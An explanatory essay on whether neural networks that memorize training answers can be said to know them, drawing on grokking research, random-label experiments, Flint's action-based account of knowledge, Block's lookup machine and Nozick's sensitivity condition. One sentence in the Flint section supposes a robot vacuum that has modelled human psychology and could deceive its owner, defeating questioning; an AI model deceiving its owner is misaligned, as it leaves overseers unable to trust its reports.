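# Whether a memorizing neural network knows the answers it reproduces

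## What separates a memorized answer from a worked-out one?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. When a trained network answers a question correctly, it may have stored the answer during training because the same question was among its examples. Or it may have learned a rule, a computation that also gives right answers to questions outside those examples. Whether a network knows the answers it has stored is partly a question about how networks work and partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

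A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a pair of numbers, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are called weights, or parameters. Before training they are random, so the outputs are useless. Each training example pairs an input with a label, which is the answer the network is being trained to give, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. A training algorithm measures the error in the network's output as a single number, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. It repeats this over the whole set of examples many times, and each pass through the set is called an epoch. The algorithm doesn't check whether a label is correct, so if someone labels the cat photograph "dog", training pushes the weights towards producing "dog".

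Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network's answer matches the label. Held-out accuracy is the share of questions the network gets right among those of the same kind that researchers kept out of training. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that success on new inputs suggests the network has picked up real regularities and has not merely stored its training pairs.

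### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two, because you subtract twelve when the sum goes past it. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough that researchers can check a network on every one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on a random 30% of the pairs and held out the rest. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) uses the same share and reports 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 held-out ones.

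Suppose a memorizing network has stored only the 3,830 training answers, while an adding network has learned to add modulo 113. If 100 and 50 were a training pair, both networks would answer 37. Both have a training accuracy of 100%, so their answers to the training questions can't distinguish them. On the held-out pairs, the adding network scores near 100%. The memorizing network has no stored answers for those pairs, so it does about as well as guessing, which is right 1 time in 113, or 0.9%.

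Janati and colleagues built an extreme case of memorization by hand, a lookup table that holds the training answers and gives every possible answer a score of zero on any other pair. Their program breaks ties by picking the lowest number, so the table answers 0 to every unseen pair and is right only when the sum is 0. Over five random splits, it got between 68 and 81 of the 8,939 held-out pairs right. Trained networks can stray further from the guessing rate of 1 in 113. One network in the same work had a held-out accuracy of 0.30% early in training, about a third of that rate. The guessing rate is therefore only a rough guide to how a memorizing network will score on unseen pairs.

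A single network can memorize answers early in training and work them out later. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, training accuracy quickly reached 100% while held-out accuracy stayed low. Held-out accuracy climbed to near 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, can learn the rule too. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) describes one whose held-out loss fell to zero on the same task after about 4,000 epochs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its account of the jump on the hypothesis that training can produce two families of circuits, which are parts of a network that each carry out one identifiable computation. Under this hypothesis, both families do well on the training examples, but only one also does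 well on new examples.

There is a way to say what the adding network has that the memorizing network lacks without mentioning held-out questions at all. Freeborn takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that a pattern in some data is real only if it allows a description shorter than a plain listing, and one that supports reliable prediction. In symbols, a hypothesis $H$ compresses the data $D$ when

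$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L(D)$ is the length of the plain listing in bits, $L(H)$ the length of the hypothesis, and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves to be filled in. Picking out one answer among 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so listing the training answers takes roughly 26,000 bits and listing the full table roughly 87,000. "Add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more" takes a few hundred bits in any sensible code and leaves nothing to fill in, however many pairs the table has. Memorization, for Freeborn, is the limiting case of no compression, where what the system stores grows with the number of examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same contrast in terms of the network's insides: a memorizing model can spend unrelated weights on each pair it has seen, whereas the rule is one operation that all the pairs share.

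### Capitals and birth dates

Some questions can't be answered by learning a rule. Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815, and no computation on her name yields that date. Picking out a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits, and no hypothesis about people in general can reduce that by more than a tiny fraction. To be reliably right about a list of birth dates, a network, like a person, has to have stored them.

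Capitals are a slightly less pure example, because the rule "the capital is the largest city" gives the right answer for France and Japan, though the wrong one for Australia, Turkey and Brazil. Freeborn warns about this kind of compression, which machine-learning researchers call shortcut learning. The system relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not reflect what makes the answer right. A network might therefore get "Paris" right partly by shortcut, but it could get "Canberra" right only by having stored it.

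We learn much less from the held-out test when the facts are capitals or birth dates. A network trained without Mongolia will fail on Mongolia, as would anyone who had never heard of Ulaanbaatar. In the arithmetic example, a low held-out score counts against the memorizing network because a better method was available. No better method exists for birth dates, so a network that fails on every date it has not seen is doing as well as possible.

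An experiment by Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, comes close to a pure case of storage. Carlini inserted the phrase "the random number is 281265017" at a random place in a standard collection of English text and trained a small language model on it to predict each character from the ones before. No rule of English leads to that number, and the model was smaller than the text, so it could not have stored everything. Given the phrase up to the digits 2812, the model produced the remaining 65017. It did not produce the number when given only the words, but when Carlini compared the probabilities it assigned to all billion possible nine-digit endings, the inserted number was the most likely. The model memorized the number while it was still improving on held-out text, so one network can memorize some things while it learns general regularities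 about others.

The philosophical tests of knowledge depend on another difference between arithmetic and capitals, which is that a country's capital could have been different but the result of a sum could not. Brazil's capital was Rio de Janeiro until 1960, so it makes sense to ask what a network that answers "Brasília" would have answered if the government had stayed in Rio (presumably "Rio de Janeiro", since the training labels would have been different too). But 100 + 50 is necessarily 37 modulo 113, so asking what the adding network would have answered if the sum had been 38 seems to describe no situation at all. The label could still have been different. If a programmer had mistakenly labeled the pair 38, the memorizing network would have stored 38. Researchers measure how much an answer depends on its own training example with the memorization score, which is how much the probability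 of giving the label falls when they leave that example out. However, this score measures the effect of changing the training data, which can change without any change in the facts.

### Networks fit random labels

How little training accuracy reveals became plain with an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, and replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten. Then they trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result, with the same settings as for the true labels. They did the same with ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the networks of the Inception design, without any of the usual measures against memorizing, the accuracies were:

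| Photographs | Labels | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On held-out images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer, and the networks still fitted the data when the researchers replaced the photographs with pure noise. They could do this partly because of their size. Zhang and colleagues prove that a simple two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, this comes to about 102,000 weights, and the Inception network in the table has about 1.65 million.

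The CIFAR10 network trained on random labels reproduces all of its training labels, but only about 10% of them match what the photographs show, because each label was drawn at random from ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also has 100% training accuracy. Training accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so it is evidence about the world only to the extent that someone has independent grounds for trusting the labels.

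Networks trained on true labels do more than memorize, since 85.75% accuracy on unseen photographs is far beyond guessing. The experiment left open why a network with room to store everything so often learns something general. Regularization, meaning measures that discourage overly complicated fits, is not a simple explanation. The CIFAR10 network reached its 85.75% without it, and the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of its random labels with two such measures switched on. However, one smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when the researchers turned on a penalty for large weights. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) takes the experiment to imply that the range of functions these networks can learn is not simple even in practice. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still count the combination of memorizing capacity and good generalization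 among the most fundamental open problems in AI.

### Storing, believing and knowing

A network stores an answer if its weights contain something, put there by that training example, that produces the label when the question comes in. Testing the network with the question does not always reveal whether it stores the answer. Carlini's model had stored the number but did not produce it when prompted with the words alone. The adding network outputs 37 for 100 and 50, though its weights need not hold an answer for that specific pair.

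Believing an answer takes more than storing it, since a telephone directory stores thousands of numbers without believing any of them. On one common view in philosophy, to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to be disposed to rely on it in many different situations, such as booking a flight to visit the parliament. A pupil who is convinced that the capital is Sydney, but has noticed that the teacher marks "Canberra" as correct, will write "Canberra" in the test, having stored the answer without believing it. A network that does nothing except addition modulo 113 has very little behaviour that could show a belief, and it is unclear whether the word applies. Someone who thinks belief requires a mind will say it does not, while someone who counts any internal state that represents a fact and steers the output may say it does. There is more to argue about with language models,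 because one stored fact can affect their answers to many questions.

Much recent writing is about understanding rather than knowledge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in the network of Nanda and colleagues as a move from rote memorization to principled understanding, and Freeborn holds that a system that merely memorizes has no systematic understanding, more or less by definition. Neither conclusion extends to knowledge, since a person can know that Ada Lovelace's birthday is 10 December even though there is no principle behind the date to understand.

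Knowledge requires truth, and on most accounts it also excludes getting the truth by luck. Suppose that in the random-label experiment a photograph of a frog was assigned the label "truck". The network stores "truck", but because the answer is false, the network does not know it, whether or not it has beliefs. For roughly 5,000 photographs, the random label happened to be correct. Shown one of these that pictures a frog, the network answers "frog" every time. Even readers who grant that the network has beliefs will probably hesitate to call this knowledge, because the label was drawn at random and had only a one in ten chance of being right. A network that learned capitals from a careful almanac may have stored "Canberra" by exactly the same process, but its label was "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital. This difference in where the labels came from need not show up anywhere inside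 the network.

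## Is a correct and useful answer enough for knowledge?

A traveller looking for the Australian parliament can use the answer "Canberra" equally well whether a neural network memorized it or worked it out. One might conclude that knowledge is nothing more than having information that makes actions succeed. This view is especially attractive for machines, because we can measure success without first deciding whether a network has beliefs.

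Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, looks for a definition of knowledge in purely physical terms. He asks how we could check a claim that knowledge is building up in one corner of a sealed container full of animals, plants and computers. This matters in practice because a robot vacuum cleaner might have built up a detailed model of human psychology, and questioning it would not help if it could deceive its owner. We would have to examine the inside of the machine.

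Flint rejects three definitions based on a match between a system and its surroundings. The first, physical resemblance, fails because a map in computer memory can represent a coast without looking anything like it. The second, mutual information (roughly, how much you could learn about one thing by examining another), is too common, since light from the Earth leaves traces of human affairs even in an orbiting rock. The third counts only digital records, but a computer that merely records everything would still rank above a person who forgets the observations but can build models and act on them. None of these definitions requires the information to be useful, so Flint's fourth attempt starts from action.

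### The satellite and the go-karts

In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint imagines a computer that must send a message to a satellite and has only enough power to try once. At first, the computer has a fair chance of eventually finding the satellite wherever it is. As noisy radio signals come in, the computer narrows its estimate of the satellite's position. Just before it transmits, its success depends almost entirely on that estimate, and the message would miss if someone moved the satellite. Learning has made the computer less robust to other ways the world could be. Flint finds this counter-intuitive because we usually think knowledge makes us more flexible. But he finds the same pattern in a person from an isolated community who learns to use a search engine. The skill helps enormously in the actual world but leaves the person worse off in any world where search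 engines give false answers.

To turn this into a test, Flint compares two computer-driven go-karts. One has a camera, estimates the shape of the turn ahead and plans its steering. The other drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and drives on. Flint then imagines freezing the world as each kart enters a right turn, replacing it with a left turn, and letting things run again. The camera kart has already partly committed to steering right, so it takes the left turn worse than if it had approached that turn normally. The other kart takes the left turn just as it would have after a normal approach.

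The general procedure is to move a system suddenly into other environments similar to its own, and to compare its performance in each with how it would have done had it been there from the start. Flint states this in words, but we can write it as an average over $n$ such environments:

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P_{\text{start}}(e_i) - P_{\text{moved}}(e_i)\right]$$

Here $P_{\text{start}}(e_i)$ is the performance of a system that was in environment $e_i$ all along, and $P_{\text{moved}}(e_i)$ is the performance of the system that was moved there. The larger the shortfall $K$, the more the system had come to know about its original environment. The bumping kart scores zero. It still scores zero if we give it a hard drive that records all its sensor data, because the recordings don't affect its steering. This improves on the earlier definitions, under which the kart with the hard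 drive knows a great deal.

### An accurate map on a ship that sinks

Flint offers a counterexample to his own proposal. A sailing ship makes an accurate map of a coastline, then sinks before anyone has used the map. No action depended on the map, so comparing performances could not reveal any knowledge. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge. A network trained on the world's capitals, saved to a disk and never run is in the same position.

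A commenter called Pattern saw no problem, since the ship was acquiring information that was lost when it sank. Flint answered that if we define knowledge by the actions that follow, the ship never had any knowledge to lose. It doesn't help to add that the crew might have used the map later, because we can suppose the ship was sailing into a storm certain to destroy it. Flint also wants to know about the vacuum cleaner's model of human psychology whether or not the machine ever acts on it.

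In a comment on Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Charlie Steiner suggested that we call the map knowledge because we expect maps to have readers. If so, we can't tell whether something is knowledge by examining it alone, because that depends partly on who is around to read it. Another commenter points out that Flint's argument for the map works just as well for the go-kart's hard drive, since we could take out the drive and find accurate recordings. So it seems either both contain knowledge or neither does. The commenter separates how much knowledge an object contains from how easily a particular agent can get it out. The drive would then be harder to use than the map, because its user would have to compute the shape of the track from the sensor data.

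This seems to me the best way to rescue the action view. A further comment in the same discussion develops it by proposing that a map holds knowledge of the coast for a navigator to the extent that the navigator can adjust the steering to the coast by looking only at the map. The sunken map then holds knowledge because a navigator who had it could steer by it. However, the proposal must limit the user's effort, or a sufficiently clever user could extract knowledge from the orbiting rock as well. The commenter also left unsolved the problem of a helmsman on the other side of the world, who has no use for this map and would start using it only if we changed where he wanted to go.

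### Swapping the capitals after training

Suppose a network has stored the list of capitals and then the Australian government moves to Melbourne. The network still answers "Canberra", while a network trained after the move would answer "Melbourne". By Flint's test, the first network knew the capital of Australia.

A network that had learned a rule about the world would fail in the same way. Imagine a world of 100 countries in which the capital is always the largest city. Each question gives the name of a country and the populations of its cities. We train two networks on 80 of the countries. One stores the 80 answers and, to keep things simple, gets every other country wrong. The other learns to pick the largest city and gets all 100 right. After training, we make one of two changes to the world:

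| Change after training | Network | Right after the change | Right if trained there from the start | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every government moves to the second-largest city | memorizing | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Every government moves to the second-largest city | rule-following | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 governments from the training list move | memorizing | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 governments from the training list move | rule-following | 90 | 90 | 0 |

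When every government moves, both networks fail completely, so both count as having known the capitals. A comment by johnswentworth on Flint's post helps explain why they fail. He treats information as a constraint on action. For example, a medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. Likewise, a network with fixed weights has to give the same answer to the same question before and after the governments move, whether the answer comes from storage or from a rule.

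The last row assumes a network that can learn only the largest-city rule and can't store exceptions. With ten scattered exceptions, it would have learned the same rule from the start, so its shortfall is zero and, by this test, the memorizing network knew more. The ranking therefore depends on which changes the tester tries, and the test does not distinguish memorized answers from answers that follow a rule.

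The test gives an odd result for arithmetic too. We can't put the network that adds modulo 113 in a world where the sums are different, but we can mark its answers as if the task were subtraction. It would then be right only when the second number is 0, which is 113 of the 12,769 pairs, while a network trained on subtraction could get nearly all of them right. No fact about numbers has changed, so the large shortfall here measures only how specific the network's training is to one task.

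The test as Flint words it also has a gap, because it doesn't require the network to succeed before the move. Suppose a misprint in the training list gave Australia's capital as Sydney. If that network were moved to a world where the capital is Melbourne and the list is accurate, it would do worse than a network trained there, so it would get credit for knowing something false. Requiring the original answer to be right would easily fix this, and Flint would presumably accept the change, since he says that the worlds where a well-designed system performs well will match the actual one.

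### Lucky guesses and reflexes

A hiker at a fork doesn't know which road leads to the village, tosses a coin, goes left and arrives. Hardly anyone would say that the hiker knew the way. If knowledge were whatever makes action succeed, the coin toss would count as knowledge.

Flint's test does better than this simple version because it asks whether performance is *systematically* worse. Suppose we move the hiker after the toss to a world where the village is on the right. She walks left and misses it, but she would have had an even chance if she had been there from the start. Judged on this one toss, there is a shortfall of 50 percentage points, so she seems to have known something. If we repeat the experiment and include the tosses that come up "right", hikers who were moved and hikers who were there all along both succeed half the time, and the shortfall disappears.

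The same calculation applies to random labels that happen to be right, such as "Canberra" drawn from a list of ten cities. Over many draws, the network would be right equally often in either world, so a defender of the action view can deny that it knows the answer. But the test then assesses how the network came by the answer rather than the answer itself. This brings the view close to what philosophers call safety, the condition that the subject could not easily have been wrong.

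Not everyone wants to exclude lucky matches. In a comment on Flint's opening post, Chloe Thompson proposed measuring the knowledge that a map $r$ holds about an object's position $x$ as

$$K(x) - K(x \mid r)$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the position and $K(x \mid r)$ the length of the shortest one that does so when given the map. On this measure, a dot that someone draws at random and that happens to fall in the right place counts as knowledge. Thompson thought this an advantage, because we could then judge an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription got there. For those who disagree, she suggested taking the expected value instead, which excludes chance matches in much the same way as repeating the coin toss. She soon doubted that her measure captured how usable the information is, and the action view needs a measure that does.

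Reflexes raise a different difficulty. On a dark beach, newly hatched sea turtles reach the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon. This works well, though the hatchling has learned nothing about where the sea is. A hatchling moved to a beach with street lamps on the landward side crawls inland, but so would one that hatched there. The shortfall is therefore zero, so by Flint's test the hatchling knows nothing about the sea.

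This result depends on when "the start" was. If turtles had evolved for long enough beside street lamps, their hatchlings might crawl away from the light, and our hatchling would do worse than they do. Flint uses the term "genetic knowledge" for what natural selection accumulates over many lifetimes, and for his purposes he sees no need to distinguish it from what an animal learns in one lifetime.

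Whether a memorizing network counts as knowing the capitals depends on the starting point, which Flint's definition doesn't fix. If we start at the beginning of training, the network has a shortfall when we swap the capitals, so it counts as knowing them. If we start when someone switches on the finished network, its weights no longer change, so it would have given the same answers in either world. The shortfall is then zero, and "Canberra" is as much a reflex as the turtle's crawl. A defender could reasonably insist on counting from the beginning of training, but this makes the network's history part of what we mean by knowledge.

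### A machine that looks up its side of the conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considers an improved version of the idea behind the test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

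Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block imagines programmers writing out all those in which one party replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine could reply sensibly for the whole hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He adds that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers, because its processing would be equally elementary.

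Block is writing about intelligence, and a defender of the action view can fairly reply that a stupid system might still know a lot. But one of Block's variations applies directly to knowledge. In it, someone who understands only English memorizes responses in Chinese. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Australia, this person writes the characters for Canberra. The questioner gets a correct and useful answer, but the person who wrote it may have no idea that the question was about Australia.

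The natural reply is that one successful answer is too little action to judge by. Someone who knew the answer could also book the right flight, while the person who memorized the characters can't do anything else with them. I think this is a good reply to the Chinese example, but it doesn't settle the case of the machine. Block argues that an intelligent being's senses could deliver only finitely many distinguishable sequences of signals in a given time, so programmers could in principle store a suitable response to each sequence, including the one that calls for booking a flight.

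In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. A defender could similarly argue that a machine typing out a stored sentence isn't asserting anything, so it performs no successful action that we would need knowledge to explain. That would also rule out knowledge in a memorizing network, unless its answers are assertions in some way that the machine's are not.

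Others will object that the machine is impossible. Block uses an admittedly arbitrary figure of $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then be any of $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. We don't need this reply for modular addition, because a table of all the sums modulo 113 fits easily on any computer. On every possible question, the table gives the same answer as a network that has learned to add without error.

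Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that sensible replies should count as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. A similar condition on size would count against lookup tables for larger sums, since a table for adding on a clock with a million hours needs a trillion entries. Block answers that such a condition concerns how a system produces its replies, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his main point. Likewise, anyone who thinks that the adding network knows its sums but the complete table does not must appeal to something other than correct and useful answers, because both give the same answers.

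## Would the answer have been different if the fact had been different?

If an adding network knows its sums and a complete table of those sums does not, the difference may lie in how the network's answers are connected to the facts. The American philosopher Robert Nozick described one such connection in 1981. Roughly, you know something only if, had it been false, you would not have believed it.

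Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, a shortened reprint from his 1981 book, gives four conditions for a person $S$ to know a proposition $p$:

1. $p$ is true.
2. $S$ believes that $p$.
3. If $p$ were false, $S$ would not believe that $p$.
4. If $p$ were true, $S$ would believe that $p$.

If we write $B(p)$ for "$S$ believes that $p$" and $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ for "if the first were so, the second would be so", the last two become

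$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B(p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; B(p)$$

Philosophers now call the third condition sensitivity. Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets both the third and fourth conditions.

The third condition concerns only situations where $p$ is false but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. Nozick imagines having strong evidence that a man in his office owns a Ford. The man doesn't, but a stranger in the office does. So Nozick's belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is well supported, but true only by luck. If nobody there had owned one, he would still have believed that someone did, because he would still have believed that the first man did, so his belief is not sensitive.

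The fourth condition rules out cases like that of a man floating in a tank whose captors stimulate his brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. He meets the third condition, because he wouldn't believe this if he weren't in the tank. But he doesn't meet the fourth, because his captors could just as well have given him some other belief instead while he was in the tank.

Fred Dretske had published a similar idea ten years earlier, about reasons instead of beliefs. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017) quotes his definition and adopts much of his idea. A reason $R$ for believing $P$ is conclusive if $R$ would not be the case unless $P$ were ($\neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg R$). To know $P$, a person must believe it without doubt on the basis of such a reason, and must either know that $R$ is the case or have $R$ as an experience. *Subjunctivism and Subjunctivitis*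 (1994) accepts that every conclusive reason satisfies the formula but uses a counterexample to argue that some reasons satisfy it without being conclusive.

For a network that stored "Canberra", the nearest thing to a reason is the trace that the label left in its weights. Dretske's question is then whether the trace would have been there unless Canberra were the capital. Nozick's question is whether the network would still have answered "Canberra". (For networks, we can read "believes" as "gives the answer".)

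### The grandmother and the rubbish chute

A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill or dead, her family would tell her he was well to spare her, so she would believe it anyway. She knows that he is well, but the third condition as it stands implies that she doesn't. Nozick's remedy is to hold fixed her method of forming the belief, which was looking at him. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

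Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, puts the revised condition in symbols. If $M$ stands for using the method and $B_M(p)$ for believing $p$ by that method, it is

$$(\neg p \wedge M) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(p)$$

Some later defenders of sensitivity, such as Tim Black, mention the method only in the second half:

$$\neg p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg B_M(p)$$

Under the first formula, we consider the closest situation in which the grandson is ill and she looks at him. Under the second, we consider the closest situation in which he is ill, whatever she does, and check whether she believes from looking at him that he is well. Under both formulas, she counts as knowing that he is well.

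Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that neither formula works for every case. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so poor that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one. Her belief that her grandson is well would then be right by luck. The first formula rightly excludes it, but the second does not, because if he were ill she would be relying on her family rather than her eyes.

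Suppose Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down a well-maintained chute that has never failed. A few moments later he believes that the bag is in the basement, and surely he knows it. The first formula implies that he doesn't. His method includes seeing the bag go in, so we can consider only situations in which the bag snags on the way down, and in those he would still believe that it had arrived. The second formula gives the right result, since the closest situation in which the bag isn't in the basement is probably one in which he never dropped it, perhaps because the chute was closed.

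Other philosophers, including Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush, reply that Ernie knows only that the bag is very likely in the basement. This would rescue the first formula, but Zhao finds it implausible, because we ordinarily take ourselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not merely that it probably will. A stored answer is much like Ernie's bag, because someone wrote down the capital at one time and the network repeats it later, without any check on what happened in between.

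### A capital that changes before or after training

In 1904 the Australian parliament chose Dalgety, a village in New South Wales, as the site of the future capital. In 1908 it chose the area that became Canberra instead. If it had kept to its first choice, a careful almanac would now list Dalgety as the capital, and a network trained on that almanac would give the same answer.

If the government had instead left Canberra last month, after training was over, the network would still answer "Canberra". If this had really happened, the answer would be false, so the first condition would fail and we wouldn't need sensitivity to show that the network doesn't know the capital. The harder case is an answer that is still right, where we have to decide whether to ask what the network would have said if the fact had been different before training or after it.

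To apply Nozick's conditions, we consider the closest situation in which Canberra is not the capital, but he doesn't commit himself to a theory of closeness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* notes that we normally hold history fixed when judging such conditionals. That seems to favour the late change, in which the capital moved last month. But a government can't move its capital without earlier votes, budgets and buildings, so a sudden move would be a large departure from actual history. A different vote in 1908 would have been a small departure, but it would have changed over a century of Australian history. It isn't obvious which situation is closer.

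We have good reason to prefer the early change here. Someone who learned the capital at school and hasn't checked the news would also say "Canberra" if the government had moved the capital overnight. If late changes like this were always the relevant ones, hardly anyone would know any country's capital, and Nozick wants his account to preserve ordinary knowledge.

For less stable facts, a change after training is clearly the closer possibility. Suppose a prime minister survived a confidence vote by one vote yesterday, and a network that finished training a month ago names the right person. In the closest situation where someone else is in office, yesterday's vote went the other way, and the network would still have given the same name. So on this theory it doesn't know who the prime minister is, even though its answer is true and came from accurate data. Which reading the theory supports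 therefore depends on when the fact could most easily have been different.

Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in March 2019 and changed the name back in September 2022. A network trained on a 2018 almanac and never updated would have been right at first, wrong for three and a half years, and right again afterwards. Its answer in 2023 was true, but it would still have answered "Astana" if the government had kept the name Nur-Sultan, so by Nozick's third condition it didn't know. This seems right. The network is like Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, which shows the correct time only because it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

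The result also depends on how we describe the network's method. If the method is "answering from these very weights", and we include it in the first half of the conditional, no stored answer is sensitive, because these weights produce "Canberra" whatever the capital is. This is the same mistake, if it is one, as including the dropped bag in Ernie's method. If the method is "training on the current almanac and answering from the result", the network passes in the Dalgety case. A defender of Nozick should choose this broader description, because the narrow one would also rule out human memory, since a brain in exactly your brain's current state would produce "Canberra" in any world. A language model that searches the web before it answers uses a different method again, and its answers can reflect changes made after training.

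### How much an answer depends on its label

Nobody can rerun the vote of 1908, but researchers can retrain a network on different data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, used this idea to define the memorization score. For a training example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with } i}\left[h(x_i) = y_i\right] - P_{\text{without } i}\left[h(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

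Here $h(x_i)$ is the trained network's answer, and the probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training. Suppose that 98 of 100 networks trained with the Australian example answer "Canberra", and 1 of 100 trained without it does. The score is then 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score is above some fixed level, such as 0.5. Researchers make the same kind of comparison for language models, which they call counterfactual memorization. They measure how much better a model predicts a passage when that passage was in its training text.

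A high score proves that the answer depends on the label. It doesn't prove that the answer depends on the fact, because that also requires a label that would have been different if the fact had been. Suppose one network learned its capitals from a careful almanac, and another from a list for which someone drew city names from a hat and happened to draw "Canberra" for Australia. The two networks can have the same score:

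| Source of the label | Answers "Canberra" if trained with it | Answers "Canberra" if trained without it | Memorization score | Would answer "Canberra" if Dalgety were the capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful almanac | 98% | 1% | 0.97 | about 1% |
| names from a hat | 98% | 1% | 0.97 | 98% |

The last column assumes that the almanac's editors would have printed "Dalgety" 99 times out of 100 and "Canberra" otherwise. It also assumes that a network trained on the label "Dalgety" never answers "Canberra". The first network would therefore have answered "Canberra" with probability 0.01 × 0.98, or about 1%. The second network would have answered "Canberra" as often as before, because the draw from the hat would have come out the same wherever the capital was.

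Real networks show the same pattern on a larger scale. Feldman points out that the average score equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy. The CIFAR10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. This suggests average scores of about 0.14 and 0.90, so the networks' answers depended more on the labels when the labels had nothing to do with the photographs.

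Feldman's theory explains why training often can't favor labels that fit the facts over labels that don't. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds, such as an unusual species of bird seen from an unusual angle, and a training set may contain only one example of each. The learner can't tell from a single example whether it represents a kind that will come up again or is an outlier, so it has to store the labels of both to do well on the kinds that recur. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, with the second most common kind half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible.

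The same policy also leads the network to memorize wrong labels. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, says that during training a mislabeled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare kind. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) notes that a network can reproduce a wrong label only by memorizing it. Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores of real photographs in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and about 32% of the ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples they looked through were a mixture of unusual photographs and mislabeled ones, which could not be separated by score alone.

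*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and argues that Feldman's score measures generalization, which is whether a network can get an example right from the rest of the training set, and doesn't directly measure memorization. The paper instead measures how accurately a network can reproduce labels that researchers assigned at random, and finds no correlation between this accuracy and Feldman's score on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs.

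This criticism is partly right. The first term is close to 1 for a network that fits all its training labels, so differences in the score come almost entirely from the second term. But the second term is useful for our question because it shows what the network would have answered without the example. The proposed replacement is even further from a test of sensitivity, since a random label can't depend on any fact.

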